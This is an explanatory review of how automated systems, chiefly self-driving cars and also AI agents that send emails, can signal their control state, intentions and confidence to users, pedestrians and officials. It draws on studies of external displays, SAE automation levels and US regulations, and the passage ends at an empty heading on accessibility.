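# Signalling an AI system's control state and confidence to bystanders and users

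## What can be signalled, and to whom

The control state of an automated system is who or what is directing it at a given moment: a person, the automation, or both in stated roles. Usually nobody has to announce who is in control, because others can see who is at the wheel or who signed the letter. Automation removes this evidence. A car may steer itself with someone in the driver's seat or with nobody in the car. An AI agent (software built on an AI model that takes actions over several steps, such as sending messages or changing files) may email a stranger from its owner's address.

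Designers add signals to AI systems, from a lamp on a bumper to a line at the foot of an email. Some are for users, who operate, supervise or rely on the system. Others are for bystanders, who are affected by the system but did not choose to use it, such as a pedestrian or the recipient of an agent's email. Police officers and other officials are a third audience, because they have to work out who is responsible for what the machine did. Most of the research concerns self-driving cars.

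### Four kinds of information

A signal can show the control state, the system's intended next action, its confidence, or the human's role. These are easy to confuse, but one does not imply another. For example, a pedestrian who sees a lamp showing that a computer is driving still doesn't know whether the car will stop.

The *Grand Challenge Rules* that DARPA, the US defence research agency, wrote for a driverless race between Los Angeles and Las Vegas in March 2004 required separate signals for control state and action. Each vehicle had to flash an amber light "when, and only when" it was enabled for operation, including when it had stopped by itself and was computing a path. The light had to flash for at least five seconds before the vehicle could move. A separate red light at the rear came on only during braking. A bystander near a stationary vehicle could tell from the amber light that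 it might move, but not when or in which direction.

Later designs often put both messages on one device. *External Human–Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicle-to-Pedestrian Communication* (Rouchitsas and Alm, 2019) describes a test by Hensch and colleagues of a light bar on a car's roof. A steady turquoise light meant automated mode, a flashing one meant the vehicle was approaching, and a sweeping one meant it was yielding. The passers-by interviewed in a parking area could not work out what the lights meant without help.

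Confidence is the system's estimate of how likely it is to be right, for example in judging that a shape at the kerb is a person or that an invoice contains a mistake. Car designers have mostly left it out of their signals. Rouchitsas and Alm's ideal display would show the car's driving mode, next manoeuvre, detections and ability to cooperate, but not its confidence in any of them. One prototype in their review played the words "I see you" to pedestrians, which presents a detection as fact.

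Humans can be involved in an AI system's operation to different degrees. In its 2026 rules, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) distinguishes remote drivers, who operate the vehicle from elsewhere, from remote assistants, who give the system information or advice and leave the driving to it. The strictest role is the human in the loop, who must act or approve before the system's action takes effect. Someone who watches and may intervene has a weaker role. A person can be legally responsible without doing any of the driving. Nevada DMV's *Adopted Regulation R084-11* (2012) treated whoever engaged a vehicle's autonomous mode as its operator, even if that person was not inside.

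### The SAE levels

SAE International's engineering standard *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels. At Level 0, the car gives at most warnings and momentary help, such as emergency braking. Level 1 adds sustained help with either steering or speed, and Level 2 with both at once. At Level 3, the system does all the driving under limited conditions, and the person must take over when prompted. A Level 4 system is also limited to certain conditions but does not need a person to take over within them, and a Level 5 system can drive everywhere. Levels 0 to 2 are driver assistance, and a system at Levels 3 to 5 is an automated driving system (ADS), which does the whole driving task while engaged.

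For signalling, the line between Level 2 and Level 3 matters most. At Level 2 the person is still driving, even with feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel, and must "constantly supervise", according to SAE International's public chart of the levels, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021). At Level 3 the person may look away while the system is engaged if they can take over on request. A bystander who sees the wheel turning by itself while the person behind it looks at a phone may be unable to tell whether this is a dangerous lapse at Level 2 or behaviour that may be acceptable at Level 3.

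The SAE levels describe features, not vehicles. A car may run at Level 3 in a motorway jam and have no automation engaged ten minutes later, so a badge on the boot cannot show its current control state. The level also depends on the role the design assigns to the person, regardless of what that person does. SAE International specifies that someone who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver.

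None of this vocabulary is much use on a display for strangers. J3016 is "not really aimed at the general public", according to an interviewee in SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), and most pedestrians would not understand a panel reading "Level 3". Researchers have drafted comparable scales for AI agents, which would be just as unclear to the public.

### Displays, motion and trust

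An external display, which researchers call an external human-machine interface (eHMI), is any lamp, text, symbol, projection or sound that a vehicle uses to communicate with people outside it. The simplest kind is the marker lamp, a blue-green lamp that shows only that an automated driving system (ADS) is engaged. The company Drive.ai fitted its vehicles with text panels that read "Person Driving" in manual mode, which signals a control state, and "Waiting for you to cross" when the car yielded, which is closer to signalling an intended action.

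Pedestrians also read the vehicle's own movement. A car that slows early, stops short of the crossing or edges forward gives them a cue, whether or not anyone designed the movement as a message. Any external display will either match these cues or conflict with them.

A display can describe what the vehicle is doing, as with "braking", or tell the other person what to do, as with "walk". Researchers call the first kind of message allocentric and the second egocentric, because the second takes the other person's point of view. Lyft's design for car windows used both, with "yielding" alongside "safe to cross". Rouchitsas and Alm would avoid instructions because several pedestrians may be facing the vehicle at once, and the right action may differ between them.

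Overtrust means relying on a system or its signal more than its reliability warrants. A pedestrian who crosses because a panel reads "safe to cross", without looking at the car, is overtrusting the panel if it is sometimes wrong. A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. An agent that marks 100 invoices as 90 per cent certain to contain an error is well calibrated if 90 of them do. If only 70 do, its stated confidence is 20 percentage points too high, and a user who takes the figure at face value will overtrust it. People can also overtrust a well-calibrated system by treating "90 per cent" as if it were 100.

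### Early history

In 2011, Nevada became the first US state to authorise autonomous vehicles, according to Stinnesbeck of the state's Legislative Counsel Bureau. While the state was still preparing the rules, a debate began over whether such vehicles should carry an outside signal for automated mode. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith recalls in *Turquoise lamps on cars that cannot drive themselves* that Bruce Breslow, then head of the state's motor vehicle department, called the signal the "Bresbulb".

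Nevada's rules did not include the Bresbulb. Nevada DMV's *Agency Draft of Proposed Regulation R084-11* (2011) proposed an indicator inside the vehicle for the driver, which the agency kept in the final version that took effect in March 2012. For people outside, the rules provided a licence plate identifying the vehicle as autonomous. A police officer can tell from the plate what the vehicle is capable of, but not whether the automation is currently driving.

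In September 2012, Google applied for a patent on telling pedestrians what a car will do next, whereas Nevada's earlier signal had shown the car's control state (Urmson, Mahon and colleagues, 2015, *Pedestrian notifications*). The car's computer detects a person near the road and estimates whether that person's path will cross the car's. It then decides whether to stop, slow down or carry on, and notifies the person by sign, light or loudspeaker. The inventors argued that drivers reassure pedestrians with eye contact and waves, and that a car which simply stops may not be reassuring enough.

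Accounts of the field often date this patent to 2013, when Urmson and colleagues filed a continuation of the original application. Google was not alone in this work, since the patent cites a 2012 thesis from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on communication between vehicles and pedestrians.

Academic work took longer to grow. *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Dey and Tomitsch, 2026) reviews 620 publications and finds almost none before 2017, a sharp rise in 2018, and roughly 90 to 100 a year from 2019 to 2024. Pedestrians appear in 424 of the publications and cyclists in 51. Only three deal with first responders or construction-site workers.

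### Who needs to know what, and when

According to Smith, the Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety, a UN body, recommends that Level 4 and 5 systems inform both users and other road users of their "status and intention". The two groups are unlikely to need each kind of information to the same degree.

Studies differ on what bystanders most want to know. Rouchitsas and Alm report that people who had encountered a Level 4 vehicle at live demonstrations cared more about whether it had detected them than about what it intended to do. In a parking-garage experiment, participants who had to decide whether to cross in front of an approaching vehicle rated its intention as more important than its acknowledgement of them. The different tasks may explain this, since a person about to step into the road needs to know what the car will do, and knowing that it has detected them is useful mainly as a clue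 to that.

Users have more reason than bystanders to care about control state and confidence, because they can act on this information. A driver who wrongly believes a Level 3 system is engaged may stop watching the road. A user who learns that an agent is unsure can check its work before sending it.

Officials need to know the control state so that they know whom to deal with. Since July 2026, police in California have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when they see an automated vehicle apparently break a traffic rule, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that the notice goes to the manufacturer and must include confirmation that the autonomous technology was engaged. An officer who cannot tell whether the system was on does not know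 whether to send a notice to the company or ticket the person in the driver's seat. Firefighters stuck behind a stalled car need to know which human can move it. San Francisco's transport authority complained in 2023 that automated cars had blocked traffic lanes for minutes to hours, and a 2024 state law now requires companies to keep an emergency telephone line and fit certain vehicles with a two-way voice link.

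For example, a taxi driven by an automated driving system (ADS), with nobody in the driver's seat, might approach a crossing without traffic lights where a woman is waiting at the kerb. The taxi is going to stop. The ADS estimates an 80 per cent chance that she means to cross, and a remote assistant could advise it but not steer. She needs to know only that the taxi will stop. At 50 km/h it covers 40 metres in about three seconds, so any display has to be very short, and if the taxi brakes early she may not need one. Showing her the 80 per cent figure would be worse than useless, because she already knows whether she wants to cross.

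An AI agent that handles purchasing for a bakery, for example, emails a mill to raise the weekly order from 40 sacks of flour to 60. The agent wrote and sent the message by itself. It plans to confirm the order on Thursday evening, but is only 70 per cent confident in the number because a week of sales figures is missing. The owner set a spending limit and receives copies, but did not have to approve this email and has not read it. A footer reading "supervised by our staff" would be true in a sense, but would lead the mill to believe that somebody had checked the number. The mill has hours to read and reply, so the disclosure can run to a sentence or two. But the mill has no motion cue to rely on, because the email can look the same whoever wrote it.

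| Who | What they need to know | When |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian at the crossing | Whether the car will stop | Before stepping off the kerb |
| Passenger in the taxi | Why it has stopped, if it stays stopped, and how to reach a person | During the ride |
| Driver of a car with Level 2 or Level 3 features | Whether they must watch the road | Throughout the drive, and ahead of any handover |
| Police officer or firefighter | Whether the ADS was driving, and who can move the car | At the scene, and later from records |
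| Mill that receives the email | That an agent sent it, whether anyone approved it, and who can confirm the order | Before loading the flour |
| Bakery owner | What the agent is about to send, and how sure it is of the number | While the email can still be stopped |
| Auditor or court | What the agent did, and what a person approved | Afterwards, from a record made at the time |

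## Deciding whether behaviour alone is enough

An external display costs money, takes up some of a pedestrian's attention and can be wrong, so a designer first has to decide whether to fit one. Pedestrians can already learn a good deal from seeing a car slow, stop or pull away. If they can deal safely with a driverless car using only those cues, they don't need a display to help them cross.

### What pedestrians do when the driver disappears

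In *Ghost Driver*, Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016) tested whether behaviour alone is enough by disguising a driver as a car seat and sending him around the Stanford campus in an electric Volkswagen. The car had sensors on its roof and stickers reading "Stanford Autonomous Car", but no display for pedestrians. The team filmed 67 people encountering it, 49 where a car park exit crosses a pavement and 18 at a traffic circle busy with cyclists. Of the 30 people they interviewed, 24 had noticed that no driver was visible and 26 believed the car was driving itself.

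The car's motion caused more trouble than the lack of a visible driver. Nearly everyone crossed as they would in front of any car, and only two people clearly avoided it by walking around it. Both did so on the second day, when the driver came in faster, stopped later and briefly started again just as the pedestrian was about to step out. Others hesitated or looked for a driver. One said the car "intended to start, so I stopped and waited".

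Rothenbücher and colleagues concluded that designers might not need special lights or a robotic face for most pedestrians, though warnings could help with the few who walk up to the car. The setting favoured this result because cars leaving that car park had to stop for pedestrians, so people had good reason to expect the Volkswagen to give way. They were also on a Silicon Valley campus, where a self-driving car is less surprising than elsewhere. The team did not run an ordinary car for comparison.

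In *The Case for Implicit External Human-Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles*, Moore and colleagues (2019) used the method in everyday traffic. A companion paper, *Visualizing implicit eHMI for autonomous vehicles* (2019), describes the car stopping at a crosswalk on a public road and giving no signal other than the stop itself. All the pedestrians crossed in front of it with little hesitation. A few were surprised, but most paid little attention to the missing driver. Moore and colleagues are right to limit their conclusion to "routine interactions", because a car that has stopped at a crosswalk is about the easiest case.

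A seemingly empty driver's seat does have some effect on pedestrians. *On-Road and Online Studies to Investigate Beliefs and Behaviors* (Li et al., 2020), a Dutch study with 130 participants, found that pedestrians changed their behaviour when they met a vehicle with a hidden driver.

The cars in the two American studies had no display, so the studies could not show whether people would use one. Michael Clamann and colleagues at Duke University put displays on the front of a van disguised as driverless. One display advised pedestrians whether to walk. The other showed the van's intent, according to Clamann's slides, *Did It See Me?* (2017), or its speed, according to the review by Rouchitsas and Alm. Although 76 per cent of participants reported seeing the display, only 12 per cent reported using it to decide when to cross. Asked for the main information behind their decision, 56 per cent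 named the van's distance, 46 per cent its speed, 24 per cent the density of traffic and 4 per cent the display. Clamann wrote in *Making driverless cars safe for pedestrians* (2017) that most people relied on "their old crossing strategies".

Most of those who ignored the display had therefore seen it, so a brighter one would not have changed much. If the second display did show speed, people could already judge that for themselves, and a more useful message might have worked better. The figures also depend on people knowing what influenced them, which they may not.

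### The arguments for and against a display

*External human–machine interfaces* (de Winter and Dodou, 2022) collects three arguments against displays and five in favour. Sceptics hold that displays are not needed to replace communication with a driver, because drivers and pedestrians rarely use gestures or eye contact in today's traffic. Pedestrians often cannot see the driver at night or through a reflecting windscreen, and they still manage to cross.

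Pedestrians do look at drivers when they can, though. Uttley and colleagues observed people in a car park and found that they looked at the driver in 65 per cent of encounters. In an online experiment by Onkhar and colleagues, eye contact made people more willing to cross when the car was slowing or waiting. It had no effect while the car was far away, and people did not want to cross in front of a car that was driving off, even if the driver was looking at them. This suggests that the sceptics are right about most of the encounter, but that the driver's face matters in the few seconds when a car is going slowly and has not clearly given way.

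Motion cues can also mislead. Habibovic and Davidsson analysed 56 crashes at European intersections in which vehicles hit pedestrians or cyclists. In 36 of them, the person had seen the vehicle but misjudged the situation. De Winter and Dodou count this in favour of displays, but some of these people wrongly assumed that the driver had seen them, and a car that reliably detects people and brakes would prevent such crashes without a display. A sample of crashes also cannot show how often people read motion correctly.

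Designers cannot simply invent clearer movements. Sripada and colleagues showed 1,104 people animated clips of a car that moved sideways in its lane to indicate that it would stop. The effect was small, and few participants seemed to understand the movement. Many thought the car was avoiding them or had made an error. Early braking does not have this problem, because people already know what it means.

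The best argument for a display is that it can signal a stop before the car begins to brake. De Clercq and colleagues tested this in virtual reality with 28 participants, who held down a button whenever they felt safe to cross. A car that was going to stop always began braking 35 metres away, and its display changed at 50, 35 or 20 metres. Participants felt safe sooner with any of the four types of display than with none. The gain was largest when the display changed at 50 metres, before the car began braking. De Winter and Dodou call this advance notice "superhuman performance", because human drivers have few ways to tell anyone that they are about to slow down.

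The same head start creates the main danger, because someone who steps out in response to a display when the car is 50 metres away can't yet check it against the car's motion. In a virtual-reality trial where the display came on and the car did not stop, many participants stepped into the road. If a car is already set to stop when it is 50 metres away, it could start braking there instead, which would give the pedestrian the same information with no risk of a display contradicting the car's motion. At 50 km/h, this would delay the passengers by about a second.

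Displays may also distract and confuse people. Several pedestrians may each think that a message is for them, and some people have mistaken light strips for sensors. Participants get used to a new display after several encounters, but De Winter and Dodou question whether that learning would hold under stress or time pressure.

People say they want displays. Of De Clercq's 28 participants, 23 ranked having no display last among five options. Monzel and colleagues fitted 102 airport vehicles with front brake lights for three and a half months. The 197 staff members who responded reported good experiences more often than bad ones, with averages of 3.35 and 1.99 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (very often). Opinion was more divided among people who met an automated shuttle with a display in mixed traffic. Seventeen called the external communication necessary, 8 called it helpful but unnecessary,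 and 5 called it unnecessary. But the fact that people want a display is only weak evidence that they need one. In Clamann's slides, 46 per cent of participants said a display makes the crossing decision easier, nearly four times as many as had used it.

Another objection is that designers cannot agree on what to build. Dey and colleagues had counted 70 display concepts by mid-2019, and experts still dispute the wording, the colour and whether to use text at all. De Winter and Dodou suggest that these disputes may never end and that it may be best to have no display. The disagreement is a good reason not to put incompatible displays on the road now, but it has little bearing on whether pedestrians need a display. Brake lights and turn signals also began as optional additions to hand signals, as Tran and colleagues point out, and became standard later.

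The case against displays is mostly about crossing the road, but displays have other uses. A display can show a police officer whether the automated driving system (ADS) is engaged, which the officer cannot tell from the car's braking. It can also confirm that the car has recognised someone's gesture. In a virtual-reality test by Epke and colleagues, pedestrians who gestured at a car could stop gesturing sooner when it displayed "I SEE YOU".

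### What the wider research covers

Hundreds of further experiments have not settled whether behaviour alone is enough. For their 2026 review, Tran and colleagues searched four databases in July 2025 and found 1,961 unique records. They kept 512 and added 108 from the reference lists of earlier reviews, for a total of 620. They coded the papers by topic, compared the conclusions of 55 existing reviews, and compared the research with patents, concept cars, deployed vehicles and regulations.

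The review ruled out a meta-analysis, which combines the effects measured in many studies into one estimate, as not feasible. Different studies used the same name for different measures. Some took place in virtual reality and others on roads, and some did not report the size of their effects. An average of such results would mean very little. The review can therefore show what researchers have studied, but not how much displays help.

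Researchers have mostly studied designs. In one review, 163 papers cover light-based displays and 153 cover screens or panels. Only 10 cover real deployments or on-road testing, and 14 cover malfunctions, misleading signals, overtrust and similar problems. A regulator deciding whether to allow a display needs the last two groups most. The review includes only peer-reviewed work in English, so it may miss tests run by companies, especially in China.

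Companies have taken different approaches while the question remains open. In China, Baidu Apollo and Pony.ai rely mainly on their cars' motion, and Tran and colleagues found no public record of widely deployed external displays on them. Waymo, by contrast, has kept adding messages to the roof domes of its cars. The Chinese fleets suggest that a company can operate without displays, but they don't show that pedestrians are as safe without them.

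Tran and colleagues argue that we should ask when, for whom and in which form displays are necessary, rather than whether they are necessary in general. They expect displays to be more useful in ambiguous or shared spaces than where clear rules and traffic signals apply, and perhaps also where driverless cars are still new. Children, older people and people with disabilities may need more help than experienced pedestrians. Text, symbols, lights and sounds have different limits.

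Tran and colleagues cite the accessible pedestrian signal as a precedent. It uses sound or vibration to tell blind people when to cross. Major organisations representing blind people in the United States once disagreed about whether anyone needed these signals. The debate later shifted to which junctions should have them and what kind to install. It is sensible to ask the same questions about cars, but Tran and colleagues answer with expectations and report no measured effect for any group or place.

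### Why virtual reality favours displays

Virtual-reality studies tend to show clear benefits from displays, while tests with real vehicles give more mixed results. Most of the evidence comes from simulated traffic. In Rouchitsas and Alm's 2019 review, 15 of the 20 experiments used a monitor or a headset.

Attention probably explains much of the difference. Most studies of external communication for highly automated vehicles have used simulators or virtual reality and shown people a single such vehicle, according to Safe-D's *Allusion 2*, a research project at Virginia Tech. Someone in a headset usually has nothing to do but watch that vehicle, while a real street has other traffic and other people to look at. When Cefkin and colleagues drove a car with a light strip through busy city traffic, pedestrians often did not notice the strip. Shutko and colleagues found that pedestrians looked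 at a supposedly driverless vehicle no more often when it had a display.

Participants in a laboratory may also see the same display many times in an hour, which gives them practice that a passer-by does not have. Laboratory studies often record reaction times, so a display that speeds up a decision by a fraction of a second counts as a success. Studies with real vehicles more often ask people how they felt, and their answers are unlikely to reflect such a small difference.

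Street tests have biases in the other direction. Researchers cannot put passers-by in danger, so they tend to stage easy encounters, where motion alone is most likely to be enough. People who have never seen a display also have no reason to rely on it, and Cefkin's participants said they would pay more attention to one if they were more used to it. Laboratory results therefore probably overstate a display's effect in its first week on the road, and street results may understate its effect after several years.

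Some tests with real vehicles favour displays. Rouchitsas and Alm describe one in which researchers fixed cardboard signs to a car at a crosswalk without traffic lights. Passers-by crossed more confidently when the sign read "Please go" than with no sign, and were more hesitant when it read "Stop". In the parking-garage experiment mentioned earlier, participants preferred an explicit signal to motion alone. But they had been asked to think about crossing in front of one particular car, which is more like a laboratory task than an ordinary walk to work.

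### When to add a signal

The evidence supports adding a signal only where people cannot learn what they need from the system's behaviour in time to make a decision. To check this, a designer should write down the decision and how long people have to make it, then watch whether they get it right without a signal. If they do not, the designer should try changing the behaviour first. If people still lack the information they need, a signal is worth building, provided the system has that information and people will notice the signal soon enough to use it.

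When a driverless car slows early for a marked crossing and stops short of it, a pedestrian can tell from the stop that she can cross, so she does not need a display. While the car is still slowing, she may wonder whether it is braking for her or for the traffic ahead, a difference that Lee and colleagues (2024) tested with 30 people in headsets in *Hello, is it me you're stopping for?* But the reason for the braking does not matter if she can wait for the car to stop and it then stays stopped while anyone is on the crossing. A car that lurches forward again, as the one at Stanford did, needs better software more than a display. A blind pedestrian may not be able to tell that a quiet electric car has stopped, so she could benefit from a sound but not from a light.

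A harder case is a shuttle creeping through a shared square, where people walk in every direction and nobody has a marked right of way. People near it need to know whether it is about to go or is waiting for them, and creeping could mean either. Bazilinskyy and colleagues found that pedestrians may interpret a car's crawling forward as a driver's mistake or as programmed behaviour. The shuttle's behaviour should first be made clearer, by having it stop completely or keep to a steady walking pace. In a dense crowd, it may be unable to do either and still get through. There is a good case for a signal there, provided that it describes the shuttle's next move and does not give instructions to a whole crowd. The designer would have to test the signal in the square itself. Hulse reports in *Pedestrians' perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours relating to crossing and passing interactions*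 that data are scarce on how pedestrians behave when they pass automated vehicles, as well as when they cross in front of them.

A parked driverless car gives no motion cue until it moves, and an AI agent's email gives none at all. People usually assume that an empty parked car will stay where it is, which is unsafe with a driverless car. Someone lifting a pram out from behind it needs a warning before it pulls away. A signal that comes on a few seconds beforehand, like the amber light in DARPA's race rules, gives that warning, but a light that stays on the whole time the car is parked does not show them when to get out of the way. Cyclists also need a warning before a door opens, because they cannot tell from a stationary car that a passenger is about to get out. Waymo's cars show them a message about this. For a firefighter who needs the car moved, a telephone number printed on the door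 is enough, because they can spend a few seconds reading it.

A parked car could also warn pedestrians of other dangers in the road. Colley, Li and Rukzio (2021) tested this in virtual reality with 20 people in *Increasing Pedestrian Safety Using External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles for Signalling Hazards*. Participants preferred a warning on the car to one on the pavement, and it caught their attention without significantly changing how long they took to cross. But people who get used to such warnings may treat a parked car with no warning as a sign that the road is clear, even though its sensors may have missed a hazard or be switched off.

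## Choosing a message that strangers understand

An external display has to make sense to pedestrians at first sight or after very few encounters, because they have only a few seconds to read it and no manual to consult. Drivers, by contrast, can learn a new dashboard symbol from the manual or over weeks of use. The designer of an external display has to choose the content first, then the point of view, form, colour and timing.

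### Content

Someone about to cross the road mainly needs to know whether the car will stop. As Bazilinskyy, Dodou and de Winter (2019) point out in *Survey on eHMI concepts*, a message can give the car's current state ("braking") or the state it will soon reach ("stopping"). "Braking" is the weaker choice because cars also brake for bends and traffic ahead.

Adding more signals can make a car's intention clearer to most people, but it can also create clutter. In *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems*, Marcus, Pitts and Motamedi (2025) asked 153 people how they would cross in front of an imaginary car, first without added features and then with a text panel, a speedometer, a silhouette of a pedestrian, a label identifying the car as automated, and a loudspeaker. With the features, 84 per cent found the car's intention easier to understand and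 12 per cent found it harder. Many complained of clutter. Respondents ranked the text as most necessary, followed by the car's own movement, and put the loudspeaker last.

The researchers explained the display before asking about it, so the survey did not measure whether people understand it at first sight. The number of people who would cross immediately also rose, from 1 to 13. This should worry a designer, because those 13 would step out before the car had slowed, though Marcus and colleagues treat the increase as a sign of confidence.

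### Instructions or descriptions

People often find an instruction message ("walk") clearer than a vehicle-centred one ("stopping").

Bazilinskyy and colleagues measured the difference online. They added displays to a photograph of a car on a Dutch road and asked 1,319 people to imagine it approaching them at a crosswalk. Each person saw "WALK", "DON'T WALK", "WILL STOP", "WON'T STOP" and a blank panel, each in green, red and white versions. With green text, 86 per cent said they would feel safe crossing in front of a car showing "WALK", compared with 70 per cent for "WILL STOP". With white text, the figures were 81 and 66 per cent.

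An instruction such as "WALK" probably works better than a status message such as "WILL STOP" because pedestrians don't have to work out what the message means for them. People are also used to getting instructions from pedestrian lights. *Pedestrians' Understanding of a Fully Autonomous Vehicle's Intent to Stop* found fewer errors with advice than with status messages when both were on a green background, and attributed this to familiarity.

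Most reviews nevertheless recommend vehicle-centred messages, according to Tran and colleagues. The main reason is that an instruction may reach the wrong person. Suppose a car stops for a man with a pram and its panel reads "WALK". A girl further along the kerb also sees the panel and steps out in front of a van in the next lane. "STOPPING" would have been true for both of them. A "walk" light at a junction can safely give instructions because the same system shows a red light to the traffic. A car controls only itself, and it may not have detected the van.

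Instructions also raise the question of who is liable if someone obeys one and is hurt. In 2018, Volvo advised against giving instructions, to avoid confusing people.

Giving up instructions may be less of a drawback than the survey suggests. Bazilinskyy and colleagues asked whether people felt safe, not what the message meant. A person can understand "WILL STOP" and still prefer to wait until the car has stopped. Some of the 16-point gap may be sensible caution, though the survey cannot show how much. The reviews are right about instructions, because a pedestrian who waits loses only a second or two, while one who follows an instruction meant for someone else may be hit.

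Bazilinskyy, Dodou and de Winter made 227 message versions from texts in the literature for *Crowdsourced Assessment of 227 Text-Based eHMIs for a Crossing Scenario*, and they report no consensus on the phrasing. "Waiting for you to cross" was among the clearest messages in their 2019 work. It describes the car, but "you" again lets several people each think the message is for them. "Waiting" alone would avoid this but would need its own test.

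### Text, symbols, projections and lights

In a separate survey, Bazilinskyy and colleagues showed 1,466 people in 72 countries 28 images, videos and patent drawings of displays from industry. Respondents rated the clarity of each from 1 to 5 and wrote down what message they thought the car was showing. They generally rated text as clearest. A Daimler video combining the words "go ahead" with animated eyes scored highest, and a still image with just those words and an arrow scored 4.43. The highest-scoring display without text was a zebra crossing that a Mercedes-Benz car projected onto the road, at 4.33. Light strips and bars scored lower. People mistook some displays for sensors, mainly those without text.

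The ranking is only rough, because companies made the material to promote their own designs. The 20-second Mercedes-Benz video includes a pedestrian crossing, which reveals the answer, while a patent drawing has no such clue.

De Clercq's virtual-reality experiment was fairer, since every display appeared on the same cars on the same road. The 28 participants saw each display on nine cars that stopped for them, among many that did not. At the first encounter, they felt safe for longer with the word "WALK" than with a smiley, front brake lights or a moving bar of light. Over the nine encounters, results for the other three displays improved significantly and ended up close to those for the text, which participants had not needed to learn. Afterwards, the researchers showed still pictures of each display and asked whether people felt safe to cross.

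| Display | Felt safe when it signalled a stop | Felt safe when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Text ("WALK") | 27 of 28 | 1 of 28 |
| Smiley | 22 of 28 | 1 of 28 |
| Front brake lights | 18 of 28 | 7 of 28 |
| Moving light bar | 17 of 28 | 4 of 28 |

A still picture puts the moving bar at a disadvantage, because the bar signalled a stop by sweeping from left to right. The text also had an advantage because it was the only one of the four that gave an instruction, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of words from the benefit of being told what to do.

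Simple symbols can be as clear as text. *External Human-Machine Interface on Delivery Robots* (2021) reports average clarity ratings of 5.32 for text and 4.45 for graphics among 152 respondents, but graphics scored 5.36 when they left out the robot's point of view and 3.86 when they included it. People also know the walking figure and the raised hand from traffic lights, but both symbols are instructions. A status message such as "I am stopping" is harder to draw, and *Pedestrians' Understanding of a Fully Autonomous Vehicle's Intent to Stop* found that status messages worked better as text than as symbols.

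Light bands avoid the problem of language, but people have to learn what they mean. Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to interpret novel eHMI*, had 40 people walk across a virtual road between two approaching cars. The second car sometimes signalled as it braked, using a slowly pulsing cyan band around its windscreen for half the participants and flashing headlights for the other half. People crossed about a second earlier when the car flashed its headlights than when it braked without a signal. The light band made no difference until people had seen it at least 12 times, and then they crossed only about 0.2 seconds earlier.

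The headlights were visible from further away, but Lee and colleagues think familiarity mattered too. This does not make flashing headlights a good choice. British drivers often flash them to signal that they are giving way, although this is against the Highway Code.

An explanation speeds up learning. *Learning a Simple Directional eHMI* (2026) tested a cyan strip on which a bright segment moved according to where the pedestrian stood. Half of the 30 participants first watched a video of about three minutes explaining the strip. Those who watched it decided to cross 1.35 seconds earlier with the strip than without it, compared with 0.48 seconds earlier for those who had to work it out themselves. At first, the strip did little to make the group without the video feel safer, but the benefit grew with each encounter.

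A city could show such a video in schools or on buses, but it would not reach every visitor. The participants also saw the strip many times in under an hour. A pedestrian who sees one such car a week would need months to get the same practice, and might see several makers' designs in that time. People who have learned to rely on a display may also follow it when it is wrong, a risk that Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020) tested in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*.

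### One display for pedestrians, drivers and cyclists

Most of this work concerns pedestrians, but drivers and cyclists see the same car. In *eHMI for All*, Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026) had 40 people take the roles of pedestrian, driver and cyclist in turn in virtual reality. The automated car had a cyan light band on all four sides that pulsed when the car was giving way, and participants were not told what the light meant.

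The pedestrians had to cross a two-lane road. The drivers reached a junction where three cars were deadlocked because each had to give way to another. The cyclists rode straight on while automated cars turned right across their path. Across all three roles, the band raised the average rating for understandability from 3.11 to 3.93 out of 5. People also felt safer and found the task less demanding.

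Behaviour was less uniform. When the car had the band, drivers entered the junction 1.3 seconds sooner, cyclists took 1.4 seconds longer, and pedestrians showed no significant difference. Cyclists also looked at the car with the band more in some conditions, so they may have slowed down to work out what the light meant.

Colley and colleagues conclude that one display can serve all three groups. This is plausible, but their ratings do not prove it. Participants rated statements such as "The system state was always clear to me", and someone can agree with that while misunderstanding the light. The car also gave way every time, so a person who misread the light could still cross safely. All the participants were between 21 and 30, which leaves out the children and older people a shared design would have to serve.

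### Why blue-green

Red and green have meanings on the road, but on a moving car it is unclear whether they apply to the car or to the pedestrian. One respondent in Bazilinskyy's survey asked about a blank red panel, "For whom is red?" Zhang and colleagues tested a strip that was a steady green while a car waited and a moving red while it drove. Green was intended to mean that pedestrians could go, but participants thought it meant the car was moving and that red meant it was stopping.

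Blue-green avoids this conflict. Bazilinskyy and colleagues list three arguments for it: it is easy to see, people with colour-deficient vision can perceive it, and traffic signs do not yet use it. Rouchitsas and Alm give similar reasons and add that people find turquoise attractive.

The drawback of a colour with no existing meaning is that people have to learn one, and they are being taught two for blue-green. Many researchers use cyan to show that a car is giving way, while Mercedes-Benz has approval to use turquoise marker lamps to show that its automated driving system (ADS) is engaged. A pedestrian who has learned the first meaning could see a marker lamp on a car travelling at full speed and step out in front of it. If regulators reserve blue-green for marker lamps, displays that signal a stop will need to use another colour, words or symbols.

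Colour can reinforce text but has little effect alone. In Bazilinskyy's survey, changing "WALK" from red to green raised the share of people who felt safe from 64 to 86 per cent. Changing a blank panel from red to green raised it only from 20 to 25 per cent, and about a quarter of people were unsure.

### Timing and distance

A "stopping" message should appear once the car has committed to stopping and disappear before the car moves off again. In De Clercq's experiment, participants felt safe for 65 per cent of the encounter without a display, 70 per cent when the display changed at 20 metres and 79 per cent when it changed at 50 metres.

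Early messages have to be readable from far away, which limits how long they can be. A person with normal eyesight can just read a letter about 7 centimetres high at 50 metres, and someone with half that acuity needs 15 centimetres. At that larger size, "WAITING FOR YOU TO CROSS" would be more than 2 metres long, wider than most cars, while "STOPPING" would be less than a metre. Designers sometimes borrow a text-size rule from ISO 9241-303, a standard for electronic displays, but Tran and colleagues note that experts dispute whether it suits the longer distances on a road.

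### People who cannot see or read the display

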